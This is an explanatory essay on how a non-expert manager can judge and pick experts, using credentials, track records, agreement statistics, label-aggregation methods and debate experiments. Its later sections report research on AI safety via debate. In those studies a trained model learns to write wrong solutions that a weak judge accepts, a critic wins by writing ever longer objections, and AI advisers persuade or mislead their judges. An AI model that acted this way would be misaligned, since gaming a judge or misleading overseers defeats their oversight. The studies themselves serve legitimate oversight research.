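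Levy compares the novice to a scientist who judges a field outside their own. Philosophers call this "epistemic trespassing" and regard such judgments as unreliable. If even trained scientists judge poorly outside their fields, novices who try to settle a dispute between experts should expect to do at least as badly. Levy accepts that people use credentials all the time, but thinks credentials only extend trust that people already have. Just as people who trust well-known universities will trust their graduates, someone who trusts a fringe institute will trust the people it honors, and checking credentials more carefully would not help that person.

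Levy discusses a more hopeful view from another philosopher, Johnny Brennan. Brennan agrees that Anderson's criteria are hard to apply. For example, he considers William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change, an outsider to climate science, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy adds that climate science relies on physics, so a novice can't tell whether Happer is an outsider just from his being a physicist. Brennan proposes that novices examine how they judge experts, which he thinks would help them choose better. The manager, for instance, could ask whether a biologist's degree would seem just as impressive if the biologist had given the opposite grade. This might catch some favoritism, but it wouldn't teach the manager which degrees matter.

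Levy's argument is strongest for public disputes in which the two sides disagree about what counts as success. Levy accepts that novices can easily read some track records, but says that disputes where they can do so rarely last. Track records are similarly easy to read in many hiring decisions. A company that has given several hundred candidates the same questions with known answers can compare the scores of people with and without a particular certificate. If the holders do better, the company has evidence that the certificate is useful without having to judge the body that accredited the university.

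Whole communities may be able to learn whom to trust in a similar way. Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, used real people's probability judgments in a computer simulation. The simulated members started with no information about who was an expert and gradually learned to give more weight to peers who outperformed them. They learned faster when they shared information about reputations. But this kind of learning depends on finding out who was right. For questions whose answers nobody can check, a company has to rely on a certifier's record with related questions, so Levy's objection still largely applies.

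### Using credentials as a minimum requirement

A novice should require the lowest credential that shows a candidate has probably learned what the job demands, or equivalent experience, and should not use credentials to rank the people who qualify. For example, they might require either a doctorate in cell biology or three years of running cell cultures. A Nobel-winning cell biologist and a recent doctoral graduate in cell biology would both qualify and then take the same test.

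Suppose 25 biologists qualify and the manager has time to interview only five. If publication counts don't predict accuracy among them, choosing the five with the most publications gives a 20% chance of including the most accurate biologist, the same as choosing five at random. The manager would do better to give all 25 a short test with known answers and interview those who do well.

The minimum could be wrong, so the manager should occasionally let a few people who fall just short take the test. If they do as well as the people who qualify, the minimum is excluding good candidates. If nearly everyone who barely qualifies fails, the manager can raise the minimum to avoid testing people who are likely to fail. When the law or a contract sets the minimum, the manager can only add to it. The manager should always confirm a credential with the body that issued it, since candidates sometimes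 invent credentials.

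## Agreement among experts

A manager who can't test biologists can still ask several of them the same question and compare their answers. The comparison can help the manager decide which answer to accept, for instance when four biologists mark a model's explanation correct and a fifth marks it wrong. It can also help the manager decide which biologists to keep, since someone who rarely agrees with the rest may be less skilled. Both uses depend on the experts not making the same mistakes.

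### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose the manager thinks an explanation is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. A biologist who is right 80% of the time marks it correct. The biologist would do this four times as often if the explanation were right (80% of the time) as if it were wrong (20%). By Bayes' theorem, the manager should multiply the odds by 4, giving 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

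Goldman applies the same reasoning to a second expert. The manager needs to know how likely the second biologist is to say "correct" *given that the first already has*, and to compare that probability when the explanation is right with the probability when it is wrong:

*P*(second says "correct" | first does, and it is right) / *P*(second says "correct" | first does, and it is wrong)

If the second biologist is also right 80% of the time and the two are conditionally independent, this ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 again, and the odds rise to 16 to 1. Conditional independence means that once the truth is fixed, one expert's answer tells nothing further about the other's. If the second biologist merely echoes the first, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Most real cases fall somewhere in between:

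| What the second biologist does | Ratio | Odds after both | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Checks the first one's reasoning, and accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Copies half the time, at random, and otherwise judges independently | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Always copies | 1 / 1 = 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

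A thousand people who always copy an expert add no evidence beyond that expert's own opinion, as Goldman argues with his example of a guru with slavish followers. Even someone who agrees with a biologist only 40% of the time adds nothing if they are just as likely to agree when the biologist is wrong as when the biologist is right.

Frequent agreement is not in itself a sign that experts are copying each other. Two biologists who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually right.

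A majority can therefore be weaker evidence than a minority. Suppose three biologists say an explanation is correct because they all repeat one colleague's opinion, while two others work separately and say it is wrong. If everyone is right 80% of the time and the odds that the explanation is correct start even, the three opinions together multiply those odds by 4 and the other two divide them by 16. That leaves odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the explanation is correct. Goldman accepts that the number of experts on each side may be enough to decide the question when nearly all of them agree and each is at least slightly reliable and independent, but thinks such cases are rare.

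The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice could assume that experts formed their views independently. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

### Coady's objection

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the principle that an opinion adds no evidence if it depends entirely on someone else's. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of people who believe whatever a certain weather forecaster predicts. These people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, perhaps because they have seen this one's predictions come true. In that case they are meta-experts, and their trust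 in the forecaster is evidence that the forecast is right.

Suppose the manager thinks the first biologist is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time). The biologist's word alone raises the probability that the explanation is right from 50% to 70%. A colleague then adopts the biologist's opinion without ever having looked at the explanation. If this colleague adopts the opinions of 80% of good biologists and 20% of guessers, the probability that the biologist is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability that the explanation is right rises from 70% to 82%.

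The colleague's support adds some evidence, but any number of followers can at most convince the manager that the biologist is good. Good biologists are right only 90% of the time, so followers can't raise the probability that the explanation is correct above 90%. A second good biologist who judged the explanation independently would raise the probability to about 99%.

Goldman's formula gives the right result here if the manager puts in the right numbers. Because the colleague usually follows good biologists, the colleague is more likely to repeat a "correct" verdict when the explanation is right (59%) than when it is wrong (30%). Coady's objection therefore does not refute the mathematics, but it does show that people who copy an answer without checking it can still provide evidence if they choose carefully whom to copy.

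In *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, Alexandra (2014) finds the argument persuasive and describes how Coady applies it to climate change. Coady argues that because climate scientists know who in their field does good work, a layperson would have good reason to side with the majority even if most of them had adopted the conclusions of a few colleagues. The manager can ask a follower why they trust the person they follow, to find out whether they chose carefully. "We compared her diagnoses with later lab tests" is a much better answer than "everyone here uses her method".

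### People who agree without copying

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett shows that experts can be dependent even if they have never heard of one another. In one example, millions of people tell male chickens from female ones by the way they strut, while one person, Dawn, goes by their head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method perfectly. When Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely, because the two methods provide only two pieces of evidence. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion already counted.

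Biologists who learned to diagnose dead cultures from the same manual could all agree and still be wrong. If the manual understates contamination as a cause, all of them will miss it, even if each works alone and carefully.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that statistical independence alone doesn't make a group of experts more reliable. Wright is responding to Dellsén's proof, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, that agreement is a better guide to the truth when experts make up their own minds. Wright points out that the proof assumes dependent and independent experts are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Since dependent experts agree more often overall, their extra agreement must then be on false hypotheses. If the two groups were instead equally likely to agree on false hypotheses, the result would be reversed.

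Some kinds of dependence between experts help. A biochemist who knows the proteins and a technician who knows contamination may each be unsure why the cells in an experiment died, but after explaining their reasoning to each other, they may be able to rule out every cause but one. Wright still values experts who think for themselves, because a group with more critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a mistake. Ten identical experts would be more like one person checking the same evidence ten times, even if they worked separately.

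### Using agreement to find reliable people

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, propose a way to find accurate people without knowing any of the answers. On a yes-or-no question, two people agree if both are right or both are wrong. If a candidate is right with probability *pᵢ*, a benchmark person is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the expected share of questions on which they agree is:

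E(*S*) = *pᵢp* + (1 − *pᵢ*)(1 − *p*)

The table applies this formula to a candidate who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time.

| Benchmark's accuracy | Agreement with the 90% candidate | Agreement with the 60% candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

The gap between the candidates is (0.9 − 0.6)(2*p* − 1). The gap is positive when the benchmark is right more than half the time, zero when it is right exactly half the time, and negative when it is usually wrong, so the worse candidate looks better in the last row.

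A novice doesn't know how accurate any particular benchmark is. Kurvers and colleagues therefore compare each person with everyone else and average the results. More accurate people then have higher expected agreement as long as the others are right more than half the time on average. They tested the method on four sets of data in which the true answers later became known:

| People | Questions | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
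|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project | 94 world events | 0.84 |
| 99 people taking a quiz | 1,000 pairs of cities (which is larger?) | 0.84 |

If agreement and accuracy have a correlation of 0.56, someone in the top half for agreement has about a 70% chance of being in the top half for accuracy. With a correlation of 0.84, the chance is about 82%. Reputation was a much worse guide in the workshops that Burgman and colleagues studied, where someone in the top half for reputation had about a 56% chance of being in the top half for accuracy. Kurvers and colleagues chose people by their agreement on some cases and checked their accuracy on others. About 20 to 30 cases were enough to pick out people who did clearly better than average. The accurate people gave similar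 answers, while the inaccurate ones were wrong in many different ways.

This method takes little work for the manager and requires no answer key. The manager could have ten biologists grade the same 30 explanations and drop the one or two who agree least with the rest.

### When the majority is wrong

The link between agreement and accuracy disappeared on the cases that most people got wrong, where the few who were right disagreed with nearly everyone. A company hiring biologists to catch a model's errors can therefore use the method to find those who do well on ordinary questions, but not the one it needs most, who notices a mistake that all the others miss.

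Confidence doesn't solve this problem. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had people work alone on questions with two possible answers and say how sure they were. Koriat then paired them up on paper and took the more confident person's answer each time. When the questions asked which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, the results depended on whether most people were right:

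| Questions | Better member of the pair | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82% correct | 86% correct |
| Most people wrong | 27% correct | 20% correct |

People were more confident in popular answers, whether or not those answers were true. In Koriat's example, someone who is sure about the capital of Norway is probably right, but someone choosing between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia is more likely to be wrong if they are sure than if they hesitate. A confident majority may therefore be no more reliable than a hesitant one. Asking experts to predict how others will answer sometimes helps expose a mistaken majority.

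Kurvers and colleagues warn that the method can also fail when some people's answers are more closely linked than others'. Suppose six of ten biologists work in one laboratory and always give the same answers, which are right 70% of the time. The other four work independently and are right 85% of the time. Each of the six will agree with the other nine biologists on about 84% of questions on average, and each of the four on only about 68%, so the manager would keep the wrong people. Counting the laboratory as a single person restores the correct order, with 64% agreement for the laboratory and about 72% for each of the others.

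When questions have more than two options and wrong answers are scattered among them, a less accurate benchmark can still agree more often with the better candidate. With four options, a benchmark who is right 40% of the time would agree with a candidate who is right 90% of the time on 38% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 32%, because two people who are both wrong will usually choose different wrong answers.

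### Estimating answers and accuracy together

The two uses of agreement depend on each other. Knowing who is accurate would help the manager choose the right answers, and those answers would in turn show who is accurate. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm that estimates both, repeatedly using its estimate of one to update the other.

Imagine that five biologists, A to E, grade the same 20 explanations as correct or wrong:

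| Who disagrees with the majority | Number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 |
| One of C, D and E (each of them twice) | 6 |
| Two of C, D and E (each pair twice) | 6 |
| A and B together | 2 |

One can start by treating the majority's answers as true. A and B each match the majority on 18 of the 20 explanations, so their estimated accuracy is 90%. C, D and E each match the majority on 14, so their estimated accuracy is 70%.

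The next step is to recalculate the answers using these estimates. An answer from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and an answer from someone who is right 70% of the time multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. On the two explanations where A and B disagree with the others, the odds in favor of A and B are 9² to 2.33³, or about 81 to 12.7. A and B therefore have an 86% chance of being right, although they were outvoted three to two. On the other 18 explanations, the majority's answer remains very likely.

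The algorithm then updates its accuracy estimates by crediting each biologist for every answer in proportion to the probability that the answer is right. This raises the estimates for A and B from 90% to 98% and lowers those for C, D and E from 70% to 62%. With the new estimates, the probability that A and B are right on the two disputed explanations rises above 99%. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

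This example gives each biologist a single accuracy and assumes that correct and wrong explanations are equally common. The full algorithm estimates how common each answer is. It also estimates a confusion matrix for each person, which is a table of how often they give each answer when each possible answer is true. It can therefore distinguish a lenient grader, who passes bad explanations, from a harsh one, who rejects good ones.

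The algorithm also assumes that the graders are conditionally independent, and it can badly misjudge their accuracy if they aren't. A and B graded all 20 explanations identically, which the algorithm treats as a sign of great accuracy. But they would also have agreed if they had both pasted the explanations into the same chatbot. The manager should find out why any pair agrees this closely before giving them so much weight.

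An unreliable majority can also mislead the Dawid–Skene algorithm. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev et al., 2026) simulated three labelers answering four-option questions. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained on the Dawid–Skene answers scored 19% on a commonsense test, compared with 43% for a model trained on the majority's answers. The algorithm had overestimated the reliability of the two bad labelers and moved toward their wrong consensus.

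### Learning whom to trust while training a model

The Dawid–Skene algorithm needs several people to label each item, which is expensive. REALM, the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues propose, can work with one label per item because it compares each labeler with the model in training. It gives each labeler a reliability *β* between 0 and 1, and treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among *K* options:

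*P*(label) = *β* × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − *β*) / *K*

Suppose a labeler picks one of four options, and the model gives that option a probability of 5%. If the labeler's reliability is 0.9, the formula gives this label a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 / 4, or 7%. If the reliability is 0.1, the probability is 23%. Because the label is more probable at the lower reliability, training lowers the reliability estimate for a labeler who often gives labels like this. The lower the estimate, the less that person's labels change the model.

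In one test of REALM on labels from real crowd workers, Ghiasvand and colleagues used judgments of whether comments on Wikipedia discussion pages were personal attacks. They kept the 150 workers who agreed most with a trusted set of answers and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM produced a model that was 92.4% accurate, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels for each comment, accuracy was 93.5% for REALM, 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for majority voting.

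Keeping only the best and worst workers made the benefit larger than it would be with a typical group. REALM made almost no difference on another set of labels, which came from trained raters of similar quality. An employer that has already screened its labelers well should therefore expect a small gain.

In the simulations, REALM also ranked the labelers' reliability correctly in every three-person group. On tests with three or more options, it gave labelers who were right 90% of the time a reliability between 0.81 and 0.99, but on a test with two options, it gave equally good labelers only 0.28 to 0.44. Ghiasvand and colleagues therefore advise using the estimates to decide how much to trust someone, not as measures of accuracy. The models were small, with at most 780 million parameters, and each labeler got one reliability for a whole subject, even if they knew some parts of it much better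 than others.

Comparing people with the model is also risky when their job is to correct it. A biologist who correctly identifies a rare kind of contamination that the model always misses will look unreliable on those items, and training may give the biologist's corrections less weight. Before dropping someone with a low score, the manager should have another specialist check a sample of the labels where that person and the model disagree.

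### Looking for shared sources of error

A novice can check for many of these problems without knowing the field. The easiest precaution is to collect each expert's answer before they see anyone else's. Dellsén gives the example of a doctor who sets aside the first diagnosis and bases a second opinion only on the patient's symptoms and test results. Similarly, the manager can send the second biologist the lab notes and the model's explanation, but not the first biologist's grade.

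Non-experts can also ask what each expert's answer is based on. According to Goldman, a second expert can add evidence either by reaching the same conclusion in a separate way, such as through a different experiment, or by testing the first expert's reasons against possible objections. Two biologists who cite the same paper are not fully independent, but Alves and Posselt explain that they may still provide more evidence than one would, because each has used their own expertise to judge whether the paper is convincing.

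To check for common training, the manager can ask whether the experts studied under the same person or learned the same laboratory protocol. If they share an employer, the manager can ask whether they follow the same internal guidelines or discuss difficult cases with the same supervisor. A whole field can also share a bias. Goldman notes that researchers who compete with neighboring fields for funding may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. Asking more people in that field would not reveal the exaggeration, so the manager should include someone from a neighboring field who works with the same kind of evidence.

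Experts who have never met may also rely on the same AI model. The manager can ask which tools they used and check whether their answers contain the same unusual mistakes as a popular model's. If several experts pass on the same model's answer without checking it, the manager should count their answers as one opinion.

Questions with known answers provide a more direct check. If two biologists are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4 questions in 100. If both are wrong on 12, they may share a source of error, though some questions are hard for everyone. The manager can allow for this by comparing pairs who have the same employer, training or AI model with pairs who don't. If pairs with a shared background are both wrong on 12 questions in 100 and other pairs on 6, the shared background is a likely cause of the difference, and a panel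 of experts who share it would be less reliable than a panel of the same size whose errors are independent.

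## The quality of experts' arguments

When two biologists disagree about a grade, the manager can ask each to defend their view. Goldman describes two ways this could help a novice. The novice may follow an argument well enough to see that its premises are true and support its conclusion. If that is too hard, the novice can watch how each expert deals with the other's objections and infer which one knows more. Goldman calls these direct and indirect argumentative justification.

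### Following the argument

Suppose one biologist argues that contamination killed the cells, because the medium turned cloudy on Tuesday, bacteria often make medium cloudy, and the protein that the model identified as the cause acts too slowly to kill cells in a day. The manager can check the date in the lab notebook and read about cloudy medium in an introductory textbook. But the manager lacks the expertise to check the claim about the protein, which the other biologist denies. Even if the manager accepted all three claims, judging how strongly they favor contamination over other causes would require some knowledge of biology.

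Goldman notes that novices sometimes don't understand an expert's statement and sometimes understand it but can't check it. Plainer words help when the novice doesn't know the vocabulary, but they don't help with the claim about the protein, because the manager already understands what "acts too slowly" means and still can't tell whether it is true.

Novices can therefore rarely confirm an expert's conclusion this way, but they can sometimes show that an argument fails. If the notebook records that the medium was clear on Tuesday, one of the biologist's premises fails, though the claim about the protein could still be true.

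### Watching how experts handle objections

Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never responds to the rebuttals. A novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are good, but the best explanation for the pattern may be that the first expert knows more, which would make that expert more likely to be right.

This inference can easily be wrong, because a false rebuttal can look just like a sound one. Whoever speaks last also goes unanswered, which can make them look stronger than they are. The manager can reduce this advantage by collecting both biologists' reasons in writing, showing each biologist the other's reasons, and giving both the same number of replies.

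Quick, smooth replies may suggest that an expert has already thought through the objections, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also sound well informed. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who considers demeanor an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it. Brewer's examples are the sophists of ancient Greece and today's adversarial courts. Lawyers want expert witnesses whom jurors will believe, so experts who sound unsure may get less work even if they are accurate. A company that hires labelers mainly through interviews gives candidates a similar reason to practice sounding sure.

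Confidence is more useful once the novice can compare it with results. Suppose half of the biologists who sound certain are careful, and are right 95% of the time when they sound that way. The other half are bluffers, who always sound certain and are right 60% of the time. If a biologist sounds certain but is wrong, the odds that they are a bluffer rise from even to 8 to 1 (0.40 / 0.05). A right answer lowers those odds by a factor of only about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60), so it would take four or five right answers to make up for one confident mistake. A biologist who had called the same wrong answer a guess would deserve much less suspicion.

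### Talking like an expert

People can also sound like experts without bluffing. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk fluently with specialists about their work without being able to do it. They call the ability to do the work "contributory expertise". A researcher who spends years among physicists may learn to ask good questions and discuss experiments as a physicist would, yet be unable to run one. According to Collins and Evans, people gain interactional expertise by talking with specialists, and can't learn it from books alone.

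Interactional expertise is useful to scientists, who often review papers outside their own specialty, and to people who run large scientific projects, who need to understand work they can't do themselves. A science writer who has interviewed cell biologists for ten years might be good at judging whether a model's explanation reflects what biologists believe, but bad at working out why a particular cell culture died. Both the writer and a working biologist could do well in an interview, so the manager needs a work sample to tell them apart.

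### Experiments with debates

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems could argue opposite sides of a question so that a person who knew less than either could judge which was right. Researchers have since tested this with human and AI debaters. Their experiments also show how well novices can judge arguments between experts.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a difficult question about it. One of the answers was wrong. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In other sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team,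 took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4 argued.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with stronger AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system picked the one that seemed most persuasive. Without help, people answered 60% of these questions correctly.

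Later studies used real-world topics instead of stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges in that study started with a false belief about the topic. Both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, because judges in earlier research had tended to favor the second speaker.

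In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic adviser. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All participants could question an AI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half first read arguments for both answers.

The table shows how often the judges were right in each study. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

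| Study | Who argued | One adviser | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues | OpenAI models | 69% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

Hearing both sides usually helped, but the results in the last two rows are weak. The difference in Recchia's study was not statistically significant. Carro's judges improved from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but they had more room to improve because they started out worse than guessing. The 9-point gap between debate and a single adviser could easily be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 100 judges.

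The questions about stories suited debate because a debater could often expose a false claim by quoting the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. When biologists disagree, the nearest equivalents to the story's text are lab notebooks and published measurements, and the manager should ask both sides to quote them. People who judge research proposals often have nothing comparable to quote.

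Most of these experiments also made the single adviser wrong half of the time, but real experts are rarely wrong that often. In Recchia's study, the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so a judge who always accepted them would have beaten both groups. People who read both sides did better when the model was wrong, but not overall, and the probabilities they gave had slightly worse Brier scores (0.376, against 0.329 for the others). If the manager's biologists are usually right, asking for a counterargument to every grade could raise doubts about good grades as often as it removes bad ones. It makes more sense to hold debates only on items where the biologists already disagree.

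A single adviser becomes more likely to mislead a judge as their skill grows. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive single advisers made an AI judge less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made it more accurate because they became better at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods.

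### When AI models do the judging

A company could ask an AI model to judge the biologists' arguments. In the study by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Later rounds of rebuttal added nothing. This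 explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations, but it suggests that the manager could review a disputed grade with little effort by getting one independent critique and checking its claims.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. When the judge worked without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic to raise objections kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. But in early trials, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The judge favored length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

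### What it means to be persuaded

Human listeners also respond to quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how much people agreed with a political position before and after they discussed it by text with an AI model or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

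AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI also used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, so sounding certain doesn't explain its success.

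The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when a speaker's claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had made things up. Most of the effect on opinions wore off within ten months, but a manager who accepts a persuasive biologist's grade will probably have used it to train the AI system long before then.

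Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they are better evidence about listening to a single adviser than about judging a debate. They were also about policy, where there is often no agreed right answer. The study by Rahman and colleagues used claims with known answers, so it can show how strongly a judge's agreement indicates that an adviser is right. Judges ended up agreeing with a single AI adviser in about 84% of the sessions in which it defended the truth, and in about 63% of those in which it defended a falsehood. Agreement was therefore about 1.3 times as likely when the adviser defended the truth, so a judge who at first thought the adviser equally likely to be right or wrong, and ended up agreeing with it, should have been only about 57% sure that it was right.

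A manager who feels convinced by a long argument should therefore check some of its claims before accepting the grade. If a fifth of the claims are false, checking five at random gives about a 67% chance of finding at least one false claim. The manager should choose which claims to check, since the biologist may point to the strongest. An unfocused web search is a poor substitute. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched an AI model's answers online became more confident even in the wrong ones.

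### Choosing a good judge

The manager can have someone else judge the arguments. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell were concerned about how human biases would affect debate, and proposed selecting people who judge well and training them. Such a person would need to be good at deciding which of two biologists is right, but wouldn't need to be a biologist.

Michael and colleagues found signs that some people are better at judging debates than others. Their two best judges heard 36 human debates between them and were right in every one. This may have been luck, because if 19 judges of average skill had each heard 18 debates, there would be about a 20% chance of at least two perfect records. The manager could test possible judges more thoroughly by giving them written arguments from old disputes that a laboratory later settled.

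Other ways of choosing judges have less support. In Recchia's study, accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with scores on a numeracy test and 0.15 with scores on a formal logic test. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations, but this doesn't show whether the nine they dropped would have done worse. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates that researchers had manipulated to exploit common biases. Those who reported more experience debating or judging were no more accurate.

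The most confident judges of those manipulated debates were right less than half the time. In ordinary debates, a judge's confidence has been more informative. Khan and colleagues found that judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, as they were on about two thirds of the questions. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the same cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. A manager could accept a judge's confident decisions and send the rest to another expert, but should be more careful if either biologist has a reason to manipulate the judge.

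Training could start by teaching judges not to end debates too early, a habit that caused many errors in the study by Michael and colleagues. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they had stopped right after changing their minds. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. Better judges can't prevent every error, though, because in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence.

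### Questions to ask a candidate

The kind of detail in an expert's answers can help a novice judge how well the expert knows a topic. 4gravitons' *How Expert Is That Expert?*, a physicist's blog post, describes a cosmologist answering three questions after a talk. On quantum gravity, the cosmologist mentioned a few terms but no specific results. On a dispute about how fast the universe is expanding, the cosmologist referred to particular papers and planned measurements. On machine learning, which the cosmologist used at work, they made many remarks like "I tried that, but it doesn't work". The physicist would trust the last answer most and the first least.

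A reader objected that scientists are often most biased about their own work. The physicist replied that they may exaggerate its importance, but that practical details, such as why an obvious method fails, are much harder to distort. The manager can ask questions that bring out this kind of detail:

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| What result would change your mind? | "If the medium grows no bacteria by Friday, I'm wrong" | "Nothing", or a result nobody could obtain |
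| What is the best argument against your answer? | An objection that the other expert also raises | An attack on the other expert |
| Which of your claims can I check myself? | A page in the notebook or a published measurement | "You'll have to trust my experience" |
| When did you last get a case like this wrong? | A particular case, and how they found out | They can't think of one |
| Which part of this is outside your specialty? | A specific part, and who would know more | "None of it" |

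Asking experts what would change their minds is the most useful question, because it can turn a dispute that only experts can judge into one that a non-expert can check. The manager can't tell whether the protein acts too slowly, but can pay a laboratory to look for bacteria and read the result. The manager should ask both biologists what they expect before the test, since a result that both predict won't help to decide between them.

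Candidates' replies are weaker evidence when no test follows them. Candidates can learn which answers sound good, and they can use a chatbot to write a convincing story about a failed experiment. Asking for the date and the notebook page makes such a story harder to fake. An honest expert may also reply badly because they are nervous or working in a second language.

The manager can test whether candidates who give better explanations are also more accurate by asking them to explain their answers to some questions with known answers. Someone who hasn't seen the answer key should rate the explanations, and the manager can then compare the ratings with the candidates' accuracy. With 30 candidates, a correlation below about 0.36 could easily be due to chance. If the ratings don't predict accuracy, the manager should stop using them to choose people.

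## Combining the signals and forming a panel

The signals available to the manager differ in cost as well as in how well they predict accuracy. It makes sense to apply the cheap ones to everyone and the expensive ones to whoever is left:

1. Screen candidates on the lowest credential or experience that the work requires, and drop anyone who would gain from a particular answer.
2. Give everyone who passes the same test with known answers, shrink the scores toward the average of earlier candidates, and rank people by the result.
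3. Compare the mistakes of the top scorers to find people who tend to be wrong on the same questions.
4. Form a panel of three to five people who score well and make different mistakes, and have them answer separately.
5. Check a random sample of the panel's answers as results come in, and give more weight to the people who turn out to be right.

The remaining signals have smaller roles. Reputation can break a tie in step 2, and agreement with other candidates can replace the test scores if the manager has no answer key. Experts' arguments are most useful after step 4, on the items the panelists disagree on.

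### Three candidates

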